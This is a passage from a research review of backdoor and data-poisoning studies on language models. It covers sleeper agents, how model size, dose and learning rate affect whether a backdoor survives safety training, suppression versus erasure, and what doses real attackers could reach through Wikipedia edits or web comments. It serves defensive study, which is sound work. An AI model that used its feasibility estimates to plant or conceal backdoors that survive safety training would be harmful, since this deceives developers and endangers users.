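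Other results on learning are mixed too. Bowen and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Alexander Wan and others, who poisoned models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. In attacks meant to make a model misread negative texts as positive, the smallest model did so 40% of the time and the other two almost always. In attacks meant to make the model's answers useless, the largest model was the least susceptible. The gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues took between 100 and 250 documents to insert at every size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models could therefore have a modest advantage in learning it, but not a tenfold one.

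Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, found no clear effect of model size. They flipped labels in the preference data used to train reward models, so that the models would favour harmful answers when the trigger was present. With 212 poisoned examples (0.5% of the data), the reward model's accuracy at picking the safer answer to a triggered prompt fell to about 40% at both 7 and 13 billion parameters, compared with 73% for a clean reward model on ordinary prompts.

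Models of 7 and 13 billion parameters are too close in size to show much about the effect of scale. Even the strongest trend in the table would add only about 0.04 to the score between them, and chance differences between training runs could easily hide that. Rando and Tramèr also report that in models of up to 13 billion parameters, an attacker must mislabel about 5% of the data for the backdoor to survive RLHF. But the RLHF in their experiment used the poisoned reward model and included triggered prompts, so it helped to plant the backdoor. Their figure is therefore a threshold for insertion and does not show how a backdoor in a model of either size would fare under clean safety training.

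Bowen and colleagues combine their trend with the one in *Sleeper Agents* and warn that backdoors may become both easier to insert and harder to remove as models grow. Both trends could reflect a single effect, because a larger model that learns more from each poisoned example also starts safety training with a larger margin. In that case, larger models would need more safety training but not new methods.

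### A strong size trend after poisoned pre-training

Hu and colleagues found the steepest trend with model size of any study in this report, in command-line agents they poisoned during pre-training. The table gives their results for the ordinary-text trigger and prose documents at a dose of 0.1%, averaged over three runs at each size.

| Model size (Hu and colleagues) | ASR in any of 32 attempts, after SFT | The same, after DPO and GRPO | ASR per attempt, after SFT | The same, after DPO and GRPO |
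|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 14.2% | 13.1% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 55.9% | 51.9% | 14.1% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.0% | 92.7% | 48.7% | 50.9% |

The trend is unlikely to be due to chance. All three of the largest models had higher final ASRs than all six of the smaller ones, and the probability of that would be 1 in 84 if size made no difference. The two smaller sizes overlapped slightly, with final ASRs from 0.5% to 30.6% at 0.6 billion parameters and from 24.4% to 83.5% at 1.7 billion.

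For DPO and GRPO, the table does not support Hu and colleagues' suggestion that larger models better retain a rare association through later training, which would be resistance in the strict sense. The gap between sizes already existed after SFT, and these two stages hardly changed it. The largest model lost nothing, but neither did the smallest on the per-attempt measure.

DPO was also a mild test. It involved about 220 updates, while SFT involved about 11,200 at a peak learning rate 40 times as high. SFT was about 2,000 times as intense, measured roughly by summed learning rate. If clean training weakened the smaller models' backdoors more, it most likely did so during SFT.

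Nobody can check this from the published figures, because models that have not yet learned the chat format give no usable baseline. Before SFT, one of the three 4-billion-parameter models scored 85.0% over 32 attempts and another 1.3%, yet all three ended between 87.9% and 96.7%. Researchers could measure the backdoor before SFT by giving the model the start of an unseen document in the style of the poisoned ones and recording the probability of the attacker's command. That would show whether the larger models entered SFT with a stronger backdoor or lost less of it during SFT.

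There is a slight hint that the rare-string backdoor is more resistant to further training in the largest models. Between the end of SFT and the end of training, ASR over 32 attempts fell from 3.1% to 2.1% at the smallest size, from 6.8% to 4.0% at the middle size and from 13.1% to 10.5% at the largest. The largest models lost a fifth of their ASR, and the others lost a third or more. But there were only three runs per size, and final ASR ranged from 3.8% to 20.0% among the largest models alone, so the evidence is too weak to support a conclusion.

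The trend also has an exception, although Hu and colleagues state that ASR rose with size in every configuration. When the poisoned documents were conversations, the final ASR for the rare-string trigger was 0.0% at all three sizes. For the ordinary-text trigger, it rose with size, from 0.0% to 0.3% to 3.2%.

### What changed along with size

All of these models trained on the same 100 billion tokens with the same number of poisoned documents. This kept the dose and its share of the data constant, but the smallest model trained on about 167 tokens per parameter, the middle one on 59 and the largest on 25. A small network that has to fit far more text per parameter may lose rare associations first. If so, the trend depends on the ratio of text to parameters, and it would shrink if developers trained larger models on proportionally more text, as they often do.

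Hu and colleagues held this ratio at roughly 25 for every size in their smaller runs. At 50,000 documents, ASR showed no steady trend with size, but each setting had only one run, so these results don't show whether the ratio matters.

Identical hyperparameters can also mean unequal training intensity. Consider one unit in a network, whose output is a weighted sum of n inputs:

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i$$

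Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η, whatever the size of the gradient. If all the moves push y in the same direction, the output changes by about

$$|\Delta y| \approx \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} |x_i|$$

which grows in proportion to n. A step with the same learning rate can therefore change the output of a wide network more than that of a narrow one. The hidden layers in the three models were 1,024, 2,048 and 2,560 units wide, so by this approximation each step could have up to 2.5 times as much effect in the largest model as in the smallest. That applies to the poisoned pre-training, which would strengthen the backdoor, and to the clean training afterwards, which would weaken it. The approximation is too crude to predict the balance.

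Hu and colleagues expect models far larger than theirs to be at least as vulnerable. They extrapolate from a trend across a sevenfold range of sizes to models hundreds of times larger, without controlling for the ratio of text to parameters or the training intensity.

### Models with a known starting strength

The experiment by Zhan and colleagues on software-engineering agents comes closer to isolating resistance, because they measured each backdoor's strength before clean SFT. The final ASRs did not consistently rise or fall with model size. The next table expresses both the initial strength and the final ASR as margins and shows the difference between them.

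| Model size (Zhan and colleagues) | Margin before SFT | Margin after SFT | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 9.5 | −2.4 | 11.9 |
| 7 billion parameters | 10.9 | −1.4 | 12.3 |
| 30 billion parameters | 10.0 | −2.6 | 12.6 |

Clean training weakened the backdoor by nearly the same amount in each model. The drop was slightly larger in the largest model than in the smallest, but the difference is within the error that comes from testing on 100 prompts. Taken at face value, the table shows that a backdoor is no more resistant to clean training in a model ten times as large.

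The calculation relies on the margin model and shares its weaknesses. There was only one main backdoored model at each size, so the equal result comes from a single comparison and may be due to chance.

### Results at the floor and the ceiling

Zhang and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, and saw a clear size effect in only one of their four attacks, the backdoor that makes a model repeat its private prompt. The smallest model leaked its prompt slightly less than clean models did when given a hand-written request for theirs, while the larger ones leaked more.

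The measure Zhang and colleagues used may explain part of that trend. They scored the attack by how much of the prompt the model reproduced in the best of ten attempts. Larger models copy long texts more accurately, so a small model could respond to the trigger as reliably as a large one and still score lower.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that too little pre-training may have hidden any pattern in the other attacks. Ceiling and floor effects could also have hidden one, because differences between models are hard to detect when every model scores near the same end of the scale. The gibberish backdoor reached an ASR of up to 100% after safety training, and the jailbreak had no consistent effect at any size.

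The same problem affects the clean runs by Sanderson and colleagues, in which DPO and PPO brought ASR to near zero at every size. These runs are evidence that a larger model doesn't protect a lightly planted backdoor, at least up to 8 billion parameters, but the final ASRs can't show whether the backdoor faded a little more slowly in the larger models. Sanderson and colleagues also tracked ASR during clean PPO at each size, but they don't discuss how the rate of fading varied with size.

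Sanderson and colleagues found a size difference when the attacker poisoned both the SFT data and the preference data for PPO. Poisoning 5% of the preference pairs was enough to bring out the backdoor in the larger models, but the smallest showed no effect even at 10%. They call this a capacity threshold. But the smallest model had the capacity for the backdoor, since it reached an ASR of 100% when they poisoned SFT and DPO instead, so whatever protected it was specific to PPO. The reward model in these runs rewarded the harmful answers, so the result concerns how a backdoor grows under poisoned training and provides little evidence about how it survives clean training.

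### Sleeper Agents and its smaller successors

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues compared models of different sizes only under reinforcement learning, not supervised fine-tuning, so the size trend they found covers one kind of safety training. The larger models may also have started with stronger backdoors, which could explain the trend.

Later attempts to build durable sleeper agents failed in smaller models (about 13 billion parameters), which seemed to support the trend. But those models were also trained on fewer backdoor samples than the ones in *Sleeper Agents*, so size and dose are confounded.

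The Llama replication made two of the missing comparisons. At a fixed size of 70 billion parameters, more insertion generally made the backdoor more durable. In two 8-billion-parameter models given a large dose, between 50,000 and 222,000 poisoned examples, the backdoor survived SFT with normal answers. Small size alone therefore does not make a backdoor fragile. The lower dose better explains the earlier failures, although those models may have differed in other ways, such as the use of LoRA.

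### Did the smaller Llama models resist better?

*Sleeper Agents* found that backdoors were more durable in larger models, but the replication's comparison between sizes points the other way. The larger model's backdoor was not more durable in any comparison. Among the distilled models trained with Adam, SFT with normal answers mostly removed the backdoor at 70 billion parameters but not at 8 billion. Among the undistilled ones, SFT with pirate-style answers removed it at 70 billion but not at 8 billion.

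The researchers call this weak evidence that smaller models resist SFT better, but say other replications with small models suggest the reverse. The distilled pair is the fairer test because its two models had similar doses and numbers of insertion steps, whereas the undistilled 8-billion-parameter model had far less insertion training than its larger counterpart.

But the learning rates differed between the two model sizes, both for planting the backdoor and for removing it. The removal figures are for training with LoRA.

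| Setting in the Llama replication | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion learning rate | 0.00003 | 0.00002 |
| Removal learning rate, normal answers | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Removal learning rate, pirate-style answers | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| Examples per update, pirate-style answers | about 40 | about 80 |

The distilled 8-billion-parameter model received about 40% more summed learning rate during insertion than the 70-billion-parameter one. Its advantage could therefore come from a stronger backdoor at the start (a higher m₀) rather than from greater resistance to removal. The removal settings seem to work against the smaller models, since their higher learning rate should remove a backdoor faster.

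However, raw learning rates are hard to compare across model sizes, for the reason given earlier. Layers are 8,192 units wide in the larger Llama model and 4,096 in the smaller one. If the effect of a step grows in proportion to width, halving the learning rate in the larger model makes SFT with normal answers about equally intense at both sizes. By the same rule, insertion was slightly more intense in the larger model, which should have given it the stronger backdoor. In that case, the learning rates don't explain why the smaller model did better. The rule ignores the difference in depth, and it may not apply to LoRA, so this shows only that the apparent bias could be in either direction.

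The requirement to preserve general ability may also have helped backdoors survive in the smaller models. If a small model loses its abilities sooner under aggressive training, the blue team has to stop sooner, and the backdoor may be recorded as "not removed" partly because the model was easy to damage. The mathematics score of the undistilled 8-billion-parameter model did fall by more than 20% in the one run that halved its ASR.

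The two base models also came from different releases, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, and each configuration had only one insertion run. A stronger test would use several sizes from one release and start removal at the same measured margin. Researchers could set the learning rate for each size so that loss on clean data falls at the same speed. They could then compare how much general ability each model loses by the time its backdoor is gone.

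## How the choice of safety training changes the result

The same backdoor can count as persistent or fragile depending on the removal budget, which is the amount, kind and learning rate of the training after insertion. In the Llama replication, two of the three 70-billion-parameter models kept their backdoors through one kind of fine-tuning but lost them in another. A finding that a larger dose makes a backdoor more durable therefore holds only for the removal budget the researchers tested.

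### Normal answers and pirate-style answers

In *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, the blue team took its clean questions from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, and paired them with either normal or pirate-style answers. The researchers expected the pirate-style answers to work because of results from their other projects.

| Llama model | Optimizer | Distilled | SFT with normal answers | SFT with pirate-style answers |
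|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Adam | Yes | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70 billion | Adam | No | Not removed | Removed |
| 70 billion | SOAP | Yes | Not removed | Removed |
| 8 billion | Adam | Yes | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| 8 billion | Adam | No | Not removed | Not removed |

Four of the five backdoors would count as persistent if the blue team had used only normal answers, compared with one if it had used only pirate-style answers.

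The researchers suspect that the pirate voice carries over to prompts with the trigger, so the model answers those like a pirate instead of repeating the hostile sentence. Normal answers give the model no new behavior to carry over, because half of the insertion data had already trained it to answer normally when the trigger was absent. The model can therefore learn from them without changing its response to the trigger. But a new voice doesn't always carry over. In the undistilled 8-billion-parameter model, the most aggressive pirate training only halved ASR, and normal answers at the same learning rate had no effect.

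The researchers predict that pirate training would also remove the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*. Outsiders can't check this, because those were Claude models whose weights Anthropic has not released. The backdoors survived the methods Hubinger and colleagues tried, but if the prediction is right, an alternative that takes little compute would have removed them.

Removing the backdoor reduced general ability. The blue team measured this with MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), IFEval (instructions that a program can check) and 293 problems with whole-number answers from Math-500. They describe the losses as fairly substantial, which they had expected from training on another model family's text. They think further training would restore most of the lost ability without bringing back the backdoor, but they don't report testing this.

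Pirate training lowered IFEval scores more than the other types of training did. A model told to repeat a phrase word for word would often repeat it in pirate speech and fail the test. That part of the loss comes from the style, so a developer could recover it only by removing the style.

### The learning rate used for removal

Pirate training with LoRA removed the backdoors from the 70-billion-parameter models in under 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003. At about 80 examples per step, removal used fewer than 2,600 clean examples, while insertion had used 470,000 examples. At a learning rate of 0.0001, removal took more than ten times as many steps, and the researchers say that for some models it might never have succeeded.

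A study that stopped after 32 steps would therefore report the same backdoor as removed at one learning rate and persistent at the other. Stating the number of clean examples would not explain the difference, because both runs would have used the same number.

Summing the learning rate over all steps doesn't solve the problem either. If each step lowered the backdoor's margin in proportion to the learning rate, a run at a third of the rate would need three times as many steps. The slower run needed more than ten times as many, so its summed learning rate was over three times as high. The researchers have seen this in a variety of settings but don't explain it.

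One possible explanation is that small steps let the model learn the pirate voice for ordinary prompts while leaving its response to the trigger almost untouched. Once the model has learned the voice, the clean data produces only small gradients, so further training does little more to weaken the backdoor. Larger steps disturb more of the network before the model reaches that point. If this is right, a low learning rate could make a backdoor look durable at almost any dose.

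High learning rates also damage general ability. A dose comparison would be easier to interpret if researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each backdoored model and reported the lowest ASR they could reach at a fixed loss of ability. Otherwise, a difference in ASR between two doses might arise only because the learning rate suited one model better.

### Suppression

When the researchers trained a pirate-speaking model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. They conclude that pirate training suppressed the backdoor without removing it. Training on normal answers could not have taught the model the hostile sentence again, so the model must have kept what it learned during insertion.

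The backdoor returned even when the blue team updated all the weights during pirate training and then used only a LoRA to restore the normal voice. This surprised the researchers. A LoRA can make only a limited kind of change to each weight matrix, so it seems unlikely to have rebuilt a backdoor that the earlier training had destroyed.

A simple model shows how a backdoor can disappear from the outputs and stay intact. Suppose that on a triggered prompt the network assigns a score to each of three responses, b for the hostile sentence, n for a normal answer and q for a pirate-style answer, and that

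$$\text{ASR} = \frac{e^{b}}{e^{b}+e^{n}+e^{q}}$$

With illustrative values of b = 5, n = 0 and q = −10, ASR is 99.3%. If pirate training raises q to 10 and leaves the other scores unchanged, ASR falls to 0.7%. Training the pirate voice away lowers q again and brings ASR back to 99.3%, because b stayed the same.

A study that measures ASR once, at the end of safety training, can't distinguish this from a real fall in b. It could correctly conclude that the model no longer shows the behaviour, but it couldn't predict the effect of the next round of training. Measuring the probability of the hostile sentence wouldn't help, because that probability is low in both cases.

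Suppression can also hide the effect of dose. In the same example, a weaker backdoor with b = 2 would start at 88% and fall to 0.03%. Both backdoors would look removed, although one would come back more strongly. A second measurement after ordinary-style training would show the difference.

It also casts doubt on the researchers' hope of restoring general ability without reviving the backdoor. That might work if the new training preserved the pirate voice, but few developers would want to keep that voice. If the training restored the normal voice, the evidence suggests that the backdoor would return.

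### Backdoors that return during the same training

Backdoor return, described earlier, is a separate problem because it happens while the clean data stays the same. The researchers show eight runs in which the backdoor returned. They saw this far less often with pirate-style answers than with normal ones, so the choice of removal method affects both the value of the measurement and its stability.

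In a run like this, a single measurement could fall in the dip or after the recovery. The researchers can see the dip because they know the trigger. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell when to stop training, so the lowest ASR in a run overstates the protection that developer would get.

Measuring ASR throughout the run and averaging the last part would give a fairer figure. Even then, a backdoor with zero ASR at the end of training might have returned with more steps. Repeating the run with different random seeds would show how often that happens.

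### Preference training and reinforcement learning

The studies have conflicting results on whether methods other than SFT remove backdoors. The table compares stages of clean training in three of the studies. The figures from Hu and colleagues are success rates over 32 attempts, for their ordinary-text trigger and prose documents.

| Study and model size | Backdoor behaviour | Clean training | Subject of the clean data | ASR before | ASR after |
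|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanderson and colleagues, 1.7 billion | Comply with harmful requests | DPO | Harmful requests | Over 90% | 0% |
| Sanderson and colleagues, 1.7 to 8 billion | Comply with harmful requests | PPO | Harmful requests | Over 90% | Near 0% |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion | Run an attacker's command | DPO | Harmful requests | 92.0% | 91.3% |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion | Run an attacker's command | GRPO | Command-line tasks | 91.3% | 92.7% |
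| Zhan and colleagues, 7 billion | Send credentials to an outsider | GRPO | Software tasks | 20% | 20% |

The two DPO results are the most useful pair because both groups took their preference data from the same collection, HH-RLHF. Training on this data teaches a model to give harmless answers to harmful requests, while Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor makes it give harmful ones. A triggered prompt in their test is a harmful request with an extra phrase, so it closely resembles the clean data. Nothing in HH-RLHF deals so directly with the shell commands in Hu and colleagues' backdoor.

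The dose also differed, with no more than 180 poisoned examples for one backdoor and about 500,000 documents for the other. The dose, the relevance of the clean data or the mildness of Hu and colleagues' DPO could explain why one backdoor vanished and the other was unaffected. To separate these explanations, researchers could plant both behaviours in one model at matched strength and run the same DPO on it.

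The reinforcement learning results have a similar problem. In the experiment by Zhan and colleagues, GRPO training was much shorter than SFT and its peak learning rate was a hundredth as high, so its summed learning rate was less than 1/2,000 of SFT's. The result is informative about realistic training, where reinforcement learning often takes small steps, but it can't establish that GRPO is worse than SFT at removing a backdoor when both change the model equally.

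The attack success rate even rose in some of Zhan and colleagues' tests. With the trigger in the first eligible position, it went from 6% to 12% in the 30-billion-parameter model during GRPO. On 100 prompts, a change of that size could easily be chance, and they say it is unresolved whether the increases can be reproduced.

Reinforcement learning can also fail because of how it compares answers. GRPO turns its comparison within a group into an advantage for each answer:

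$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here rᵢ is the reward for one answer, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. An update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If every answer gets the same reward, each reward equals the mean and there is nothing to learn from.

This seems to have happened in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). They trained models to choose a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question whenever the prompt contained a hint pointing to it. They then tried to suppress this behavior with SFT or GRPO, using the same number of prompts and updates for each. They took the questions a model answered correctly without the hint and measured the share for which it chose the hinted wrong answer once the hint was added (the exploit rate).

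In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the exploit rate fell from 70.3% to 5.9% with SFT and to 6.6% with reinforcement learning using GRPO. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, SFT lowered the rate from 71.9% to 3.9%, but after GRPO it was 74.8%. When Qwen3-4B received one epoch of SFT before GRPO, so that some of its answers were already normal, the rate fell to 1.3%. A poor result for reinforcement learning may therefore depend on the model it starts from.

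These experiments don't show how the methods would compare against an unknown backdoor, because He and colleagues knew the hints and included them in the clean data, which makes removal much easier. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method, SANDE, that greatly lowered ASR in a Sleeper Agents set-up where conventional safety training had failed. But SANDE needs some knowledge of the triggered response, which a developer who doesn't suspect a backdoor would not have.

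### Tests for erasure

He et al. also tested how well the suppression lasted by training the suppressed models further on either 6,000 reasoning examples unrelated to the hints or 2,000 examples of the original bad behaviour. The table gives the exploit rates for GPT-OSS-20B.

| Suppression method | Right after suppression | After unrelated reasoning data | After retraining on the bad behaviour |
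|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

PEARL, the researchers' own variant of GRPO, makes the model continue from partway through a bad answer and rewards it for recovering, so the model practises getting out of mistakes it would seldom make by itself. PEARL was not always the most durable method, since SFT held up better in Qwen3-4B after 2,000 examples of the bad behaviour.

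The original GPT-OSS-20B already had an exploit rate of 26.1% before any training to follow hints. The increase after unrelated training may therefore be a drift back toward the model's original behaviour, rather than the return of a suppressed one.

Retraining on the bad behaviour is even harder to interpret, because a model that never had the behaviour would also learn it from those examples. About 2,000 examples produced an exploit rate of 70.3% the first time, but a similar number brought the SFT-suppressed model back to only 35.5%. If the training settings were comparable, the model relearned the behaviour more slowly than it first learned it, whereas a dormant backdoor should make relearning faster. A good test would compare how quickly a suppressed model and a never-backdoored one learn the behaviour.

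The other model in He et al. had no trigger, but training on insecure code had made it give harmful answers to many kinds of question. SFT lowered the share of harmful answers to 3.8%, and GRPO after brief SFT lowered it to 3.2%. After training on another 18,000 insecure-code examples, the share rose to 14.8% with SFT and 6.3% with GRPO. The two methods differed greatly in durability even though the rates just after suppression were nearly equal. Similarly, backdoors can differ in strength even when their success rates after insertion are all near-perfect.

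Huang and colleagues tried to remove an unknown backdoor by planting a second, known one and then training that one away. Planting the second backdoor erased the original in about 56% of 115 runs, and removing the second eliminated most of the originals that remained. The removal step worked slightly better when they trained the model only to carry out the user's task than when they trained it to announce the trigger and decline. The original backdoor's attack success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs with the task-only training and in 14 of 18 with the refusal training.

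They then examined one cleaned model with a method that estimates which output words each layer promotes. The model behaved normally on the original trigger, but words linked to the backdoor were still among the top ten candidates in its middle layers. This suggests that training changed how the model acted on the trigger without erasing everything it had learned about it. However, before cleaning, such words were also prominent on an input without the trigger, where the backdoor did not fire. Their presence therefore does not establish that the cleaned model still recognises its trigger, or that the harmful action could return.

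## Whether real attackers could reach the same dose

Researchers who study persistence choose the dose themselves and can keep training until the backdoor works, but real attackers are limited to the part of training they can reach. For some that is a few web pages, and for others a whole training stage.

### What each attacker controls

| Attacker | What the attacker controls | Main limits on the dose | Training that follows |
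|---|---|---|---|
| Web author | Text that developers may collect for pre-training | How much text crawlers fetch and filters keep | The rest of pre-training and every later stage |
| Data contractor | Some of the examples in a fine-tuning set | The size of the set and how closely the developer reviews it | The rest of that stage and any later ones |
| Insider or model publisher | A whole training stage | Computing power and the need to avoid notice | Only the later stages |
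| Participating site | The updates that one site sends in multi-site training | The site's share of each combined update and the number of rounds | Rounds without the attacker and any later stages |

Hu and colleagues assume the attacker is a web author who can contribute up to 0.1% of the pre-training data but doesn't know the model's architecture, the rest of the data or the chat format. They point out that attacks on later stages of training need access that ordinary web users lack. Zhang and colleagues accept that poisoning the fine-tuning data would be more potent, but consider it less practical because developers often check those datasets by hand, which nobody can do for trillions of tokens of web text.

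Web poisoning can cost very little. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that an attacker could once have controlled 0.01% of either of two large image datasets for $60, by buying expired web domains that the datasets still pointed to. Datasets that store their text, as many language corpora do, aren't vulnerable to this attack.

An attacker can control a whole training stage without working at an AI company. Anyone with enough computing power can download an open model, plant a backdoor and publish the result, as the attacker in Zhan and colleagues' paper does. This attacker is as free as a researcher to choose the optimizer, learning rate and number of epochs, and to test the backdoor before releasing the model.

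### Doses in common units

Each 70-billion-parameter model in the Llama replication was trained on about 235,000 triggered examples, half of its 470,000 total examples. The table compares this with three doses from pre-training studies. The replication's figures and the document count for the 0.1% dose were calculated from the published settings.

| Dose | Poisoned documents or examples | Poisoned tokens | Share of the training data |
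|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 13-billion-parameter model | 250 | 420,000 | 0.00016% |
| Hu and colleagues, lowest dose | 2,500 | 500,000 | 0.0005% |
| Hu and colleagues, highest dose | about 500,000 | 100 million | 0.1% |
| Llama replication, 70-billion-parameter models | about 235,000 | at least 46 million | 50% of examples |

The last token count is a minimum. It assumes that each hostile answer repeats a three-word sentence 65 times, the average of the range the researchers used, and that each word takes only one token.

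The replication used 940 times as many poisoned examples as the smallest dose in the table and 94 times as many as the next smallest. But the 0.1% dose was larger than the replication's by either measure, so some pre-training studies assume an outsider could supply at least as much poison as these model organisms received.

Whether an outsider could supply 0.1% of a training corpus depends on its size. Hu and colleagues used 100 billion tokens in their experiments. Dolma, an open dataset for training language models, has about 3 trillion, and 0.1% of that is 3 billion tokens, or 15 million documents of the length they used. Souly and colleagues object to fixed percentages because even a small share of a large model's training data is an unrealistic amount of text for an attacker to plant.

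### The Wikipedia estimate

Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker could control more than 0.1% of a pre-training corpus through Wikipedia alone. They build on *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). Wikipedia forbids developers to crawl its live site and instead offers regular snapshots of the whole encyclopedia. If a snapshot captures a malicious edit, the edit stays in that snapshot even after editors undo it on the live site.

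By a conservative estimate, an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way. Zhang and colleagues multiply this by Wikipedia's share of the data used to train OLMo, a family of open models, which they give as 4.3%:

$$0.065 \times 0.043 \approx 0.28\%$$

They report the result as 0.27%. But the 4.3% seems to be a mistake. In Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), *Dolma*, the paper on the dataset behind OLMo, Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks supply 4.3 *billion* tokens out of 3,059 billion, or 0.14%. Zhang and colleagues may have read billions of tokens as a percentage. With the corrected share, the estimate becomes

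$$0.065 \times 0.0014 \approx 0.009\%$$

Zhang and colleagues also describe 100 billion tokens as about 5% of the OLMo data, which implies a total of 2 trillion. With that total, the result is 0.014%. Developers often repeat Wikipedia to give it extra weight, but they would have to repeat it 20 to 30 times to raise its share to 4.3%.

The corrected share is roughly 0.01%, but the amount of text is still large. An attacker who altered 6.5% of 4.3 billion tokens would poison about 280 million, nearly three times as many as in the largest dose Hu and colleagues tried. Whether the attack looks feasible therefore depends on whether the amount of poison or its share of the corpus matters more. Souly and colleagues found that the number of documents determines whether a backdoor works at the end of training, which favours the attacker, but nobody has established that it also determines whether the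 backdoor survives safety training.

In experiments at 0.01%, close to the corrected share, the gibberish backdoor survived about as well as at 0.1%, but the command-line backdoor almost disappeared. Both experiments used 100 billion tokens, so they can't show what the same share of a much larger corpus would do.

Reaching 6.5% would also require altering about 400,000 of the 6.2 million documents in Dolma that come from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. Editing on that scale shortly before a snapshot would risk alerting Wikipedia's editors, who could warn the people using the snapshot.

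### Comments on other people's websites

Wikipedia is only a small part of the text that developers collect, so an attacker might look elsewhere. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied comments posted on ordinary websites. They split the chance that a poisoned comment reaches a training corpus into three parts:

$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page has comments}) \times P(\text{comment extracted}) \times P(\text{page passes filters})$$

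For the first part, the researchers looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies most of the text in many training corpora, and found them on 3.4%. They then replaced real comments with poisoned ones in saved copies of the pages, to avoid posting anything on live sites. Text-extraction software kept 71.9% of the poisoned comments.

The filters removed far more. Rules about matters such as length and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages, a language filter kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of the rest. Together these leave 5.5%. The full calculation is

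$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.13\%$$

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the corpus would have to try about 190,000 web pages. Most of those have no comment section, so the attacker would post about 6,300 comments. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages and consider it feasible with automated posting.

However, they take the 250 from Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiments, where the documents averaged 1,680 tokens. The comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, so if the amount of poisoned text matters, 250 comments are equivalent to only seven or eight of those documents. The next table uses the survival rates measured by Graf and colleagues to give the number of comments an attacker would have to post to match each dose. It assumes that every page with a comment section accepts the post.

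| Dose to match | Comments to post, matching the number of documents | Comments to post, matching the number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 250 documents | 6,300 | 210,000 |
| 2,500 documents | 63,000 | 250,000 |
| Llama replication, 235,000 examples | 5.9 million | 23 million |
| 0.1% of 100 billion tokens | 13 million | 51 million |

The smaller doses look achievable for someone with automated tools, but the largest probably isn't. Dolma's 25 crawls yielded an average of about 99 billion tokens each, so a 100-billion-token corpus is roughly one crawl's worth of text. A typical crawl has about 2.6 billion pages, of which some 88 million would have comments. To reach 0.1% by tokens, the attacker would need to post on more than half of those 88 million pages. Longer comments would reduce that number, but moderators might notice them more easily, and the survival rates are based on short comments.

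These totals are probably too low. Some comment sections require an account, limit how fast people can post or remove spam before a crawler arrives. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that counting comment sections may overstate an attacker's opportunity, and they tested only one set of filters. But the attack could be easier in a language with little text online, because the same number of comments would make up a larger share of the training data.

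Attackers who get text into the corpus still need it to change the model's behaviour. Graf and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on text that favoured the attacker's company over a competitor, with no trigger. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to the answer favouring the attacker's company, and compared this with an unpoisoned model of the same size. The table gives the difference for three of the sizes.

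| Model size (Graf and colleagues) | Poisoned share of tokens | Increase after pre-training | Increase after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters | 0.1% | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 709 million parameters | 0.1% | 20.7 points | 0.9 points |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 0.1% | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 0.001% | 11.2 points | 2.3 points |

Clean SFT removed most of the effect in the larger models. In the largest, the remaining effect was almost the same even with a hundred times as much poison. However, the test had only 20 questions for each of three pairs of companies, so differences this small could be due to chance.

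The larger dose may have left so little partly because it lacked variety. Each poisoned model trained on only 40 different pieces of poisoned text. At 0.1%, the largest model's training data included about 52 million poisoned tokens, or roughly 26,000 repetitions of each piece. An attacker who posts the same few comments everywhere could reach a high dose in tokens and still have little lasting effect.

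### What crawlers collect and filters remove

Zhang and colleagues note that anyone can put a billion tokens on their own website, so an attacker doesn't have to use other people's. But a crawler has to fetch the text, and evidence from real sites suggests that it may fetch only a small part.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* traces the output of tools that people use to disrupt AI training. Some are tarpits, which trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Another, Poison Fountain, serves text and code with deliberate errors. This output has to pass through the same crawlers and filters as backdoor poison, though none of it is backdoor poison itself.

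Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 495 different pages from one tarpit and 14 from Poison Fountain's main feed. The tarpit could generate unlimited pages, so the crawler limited how many were stored. At the tarpit's rate, an attacker would need about a thousand similar sites to get 500,000 documents into the archive in six months, before any filtering. The rate varies widely from site to site, though, and Common Crawl stored 4,353 documents from two hosts run by another tarpit's developer.

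The researchers searched the data from two crawls in FineWeb, a public pre-training dataset, covering more than 443 million documents in total. Common Crawl had captured 36 pages from the tarpit in those crawls, and the researchers found one of them in FineWeb.

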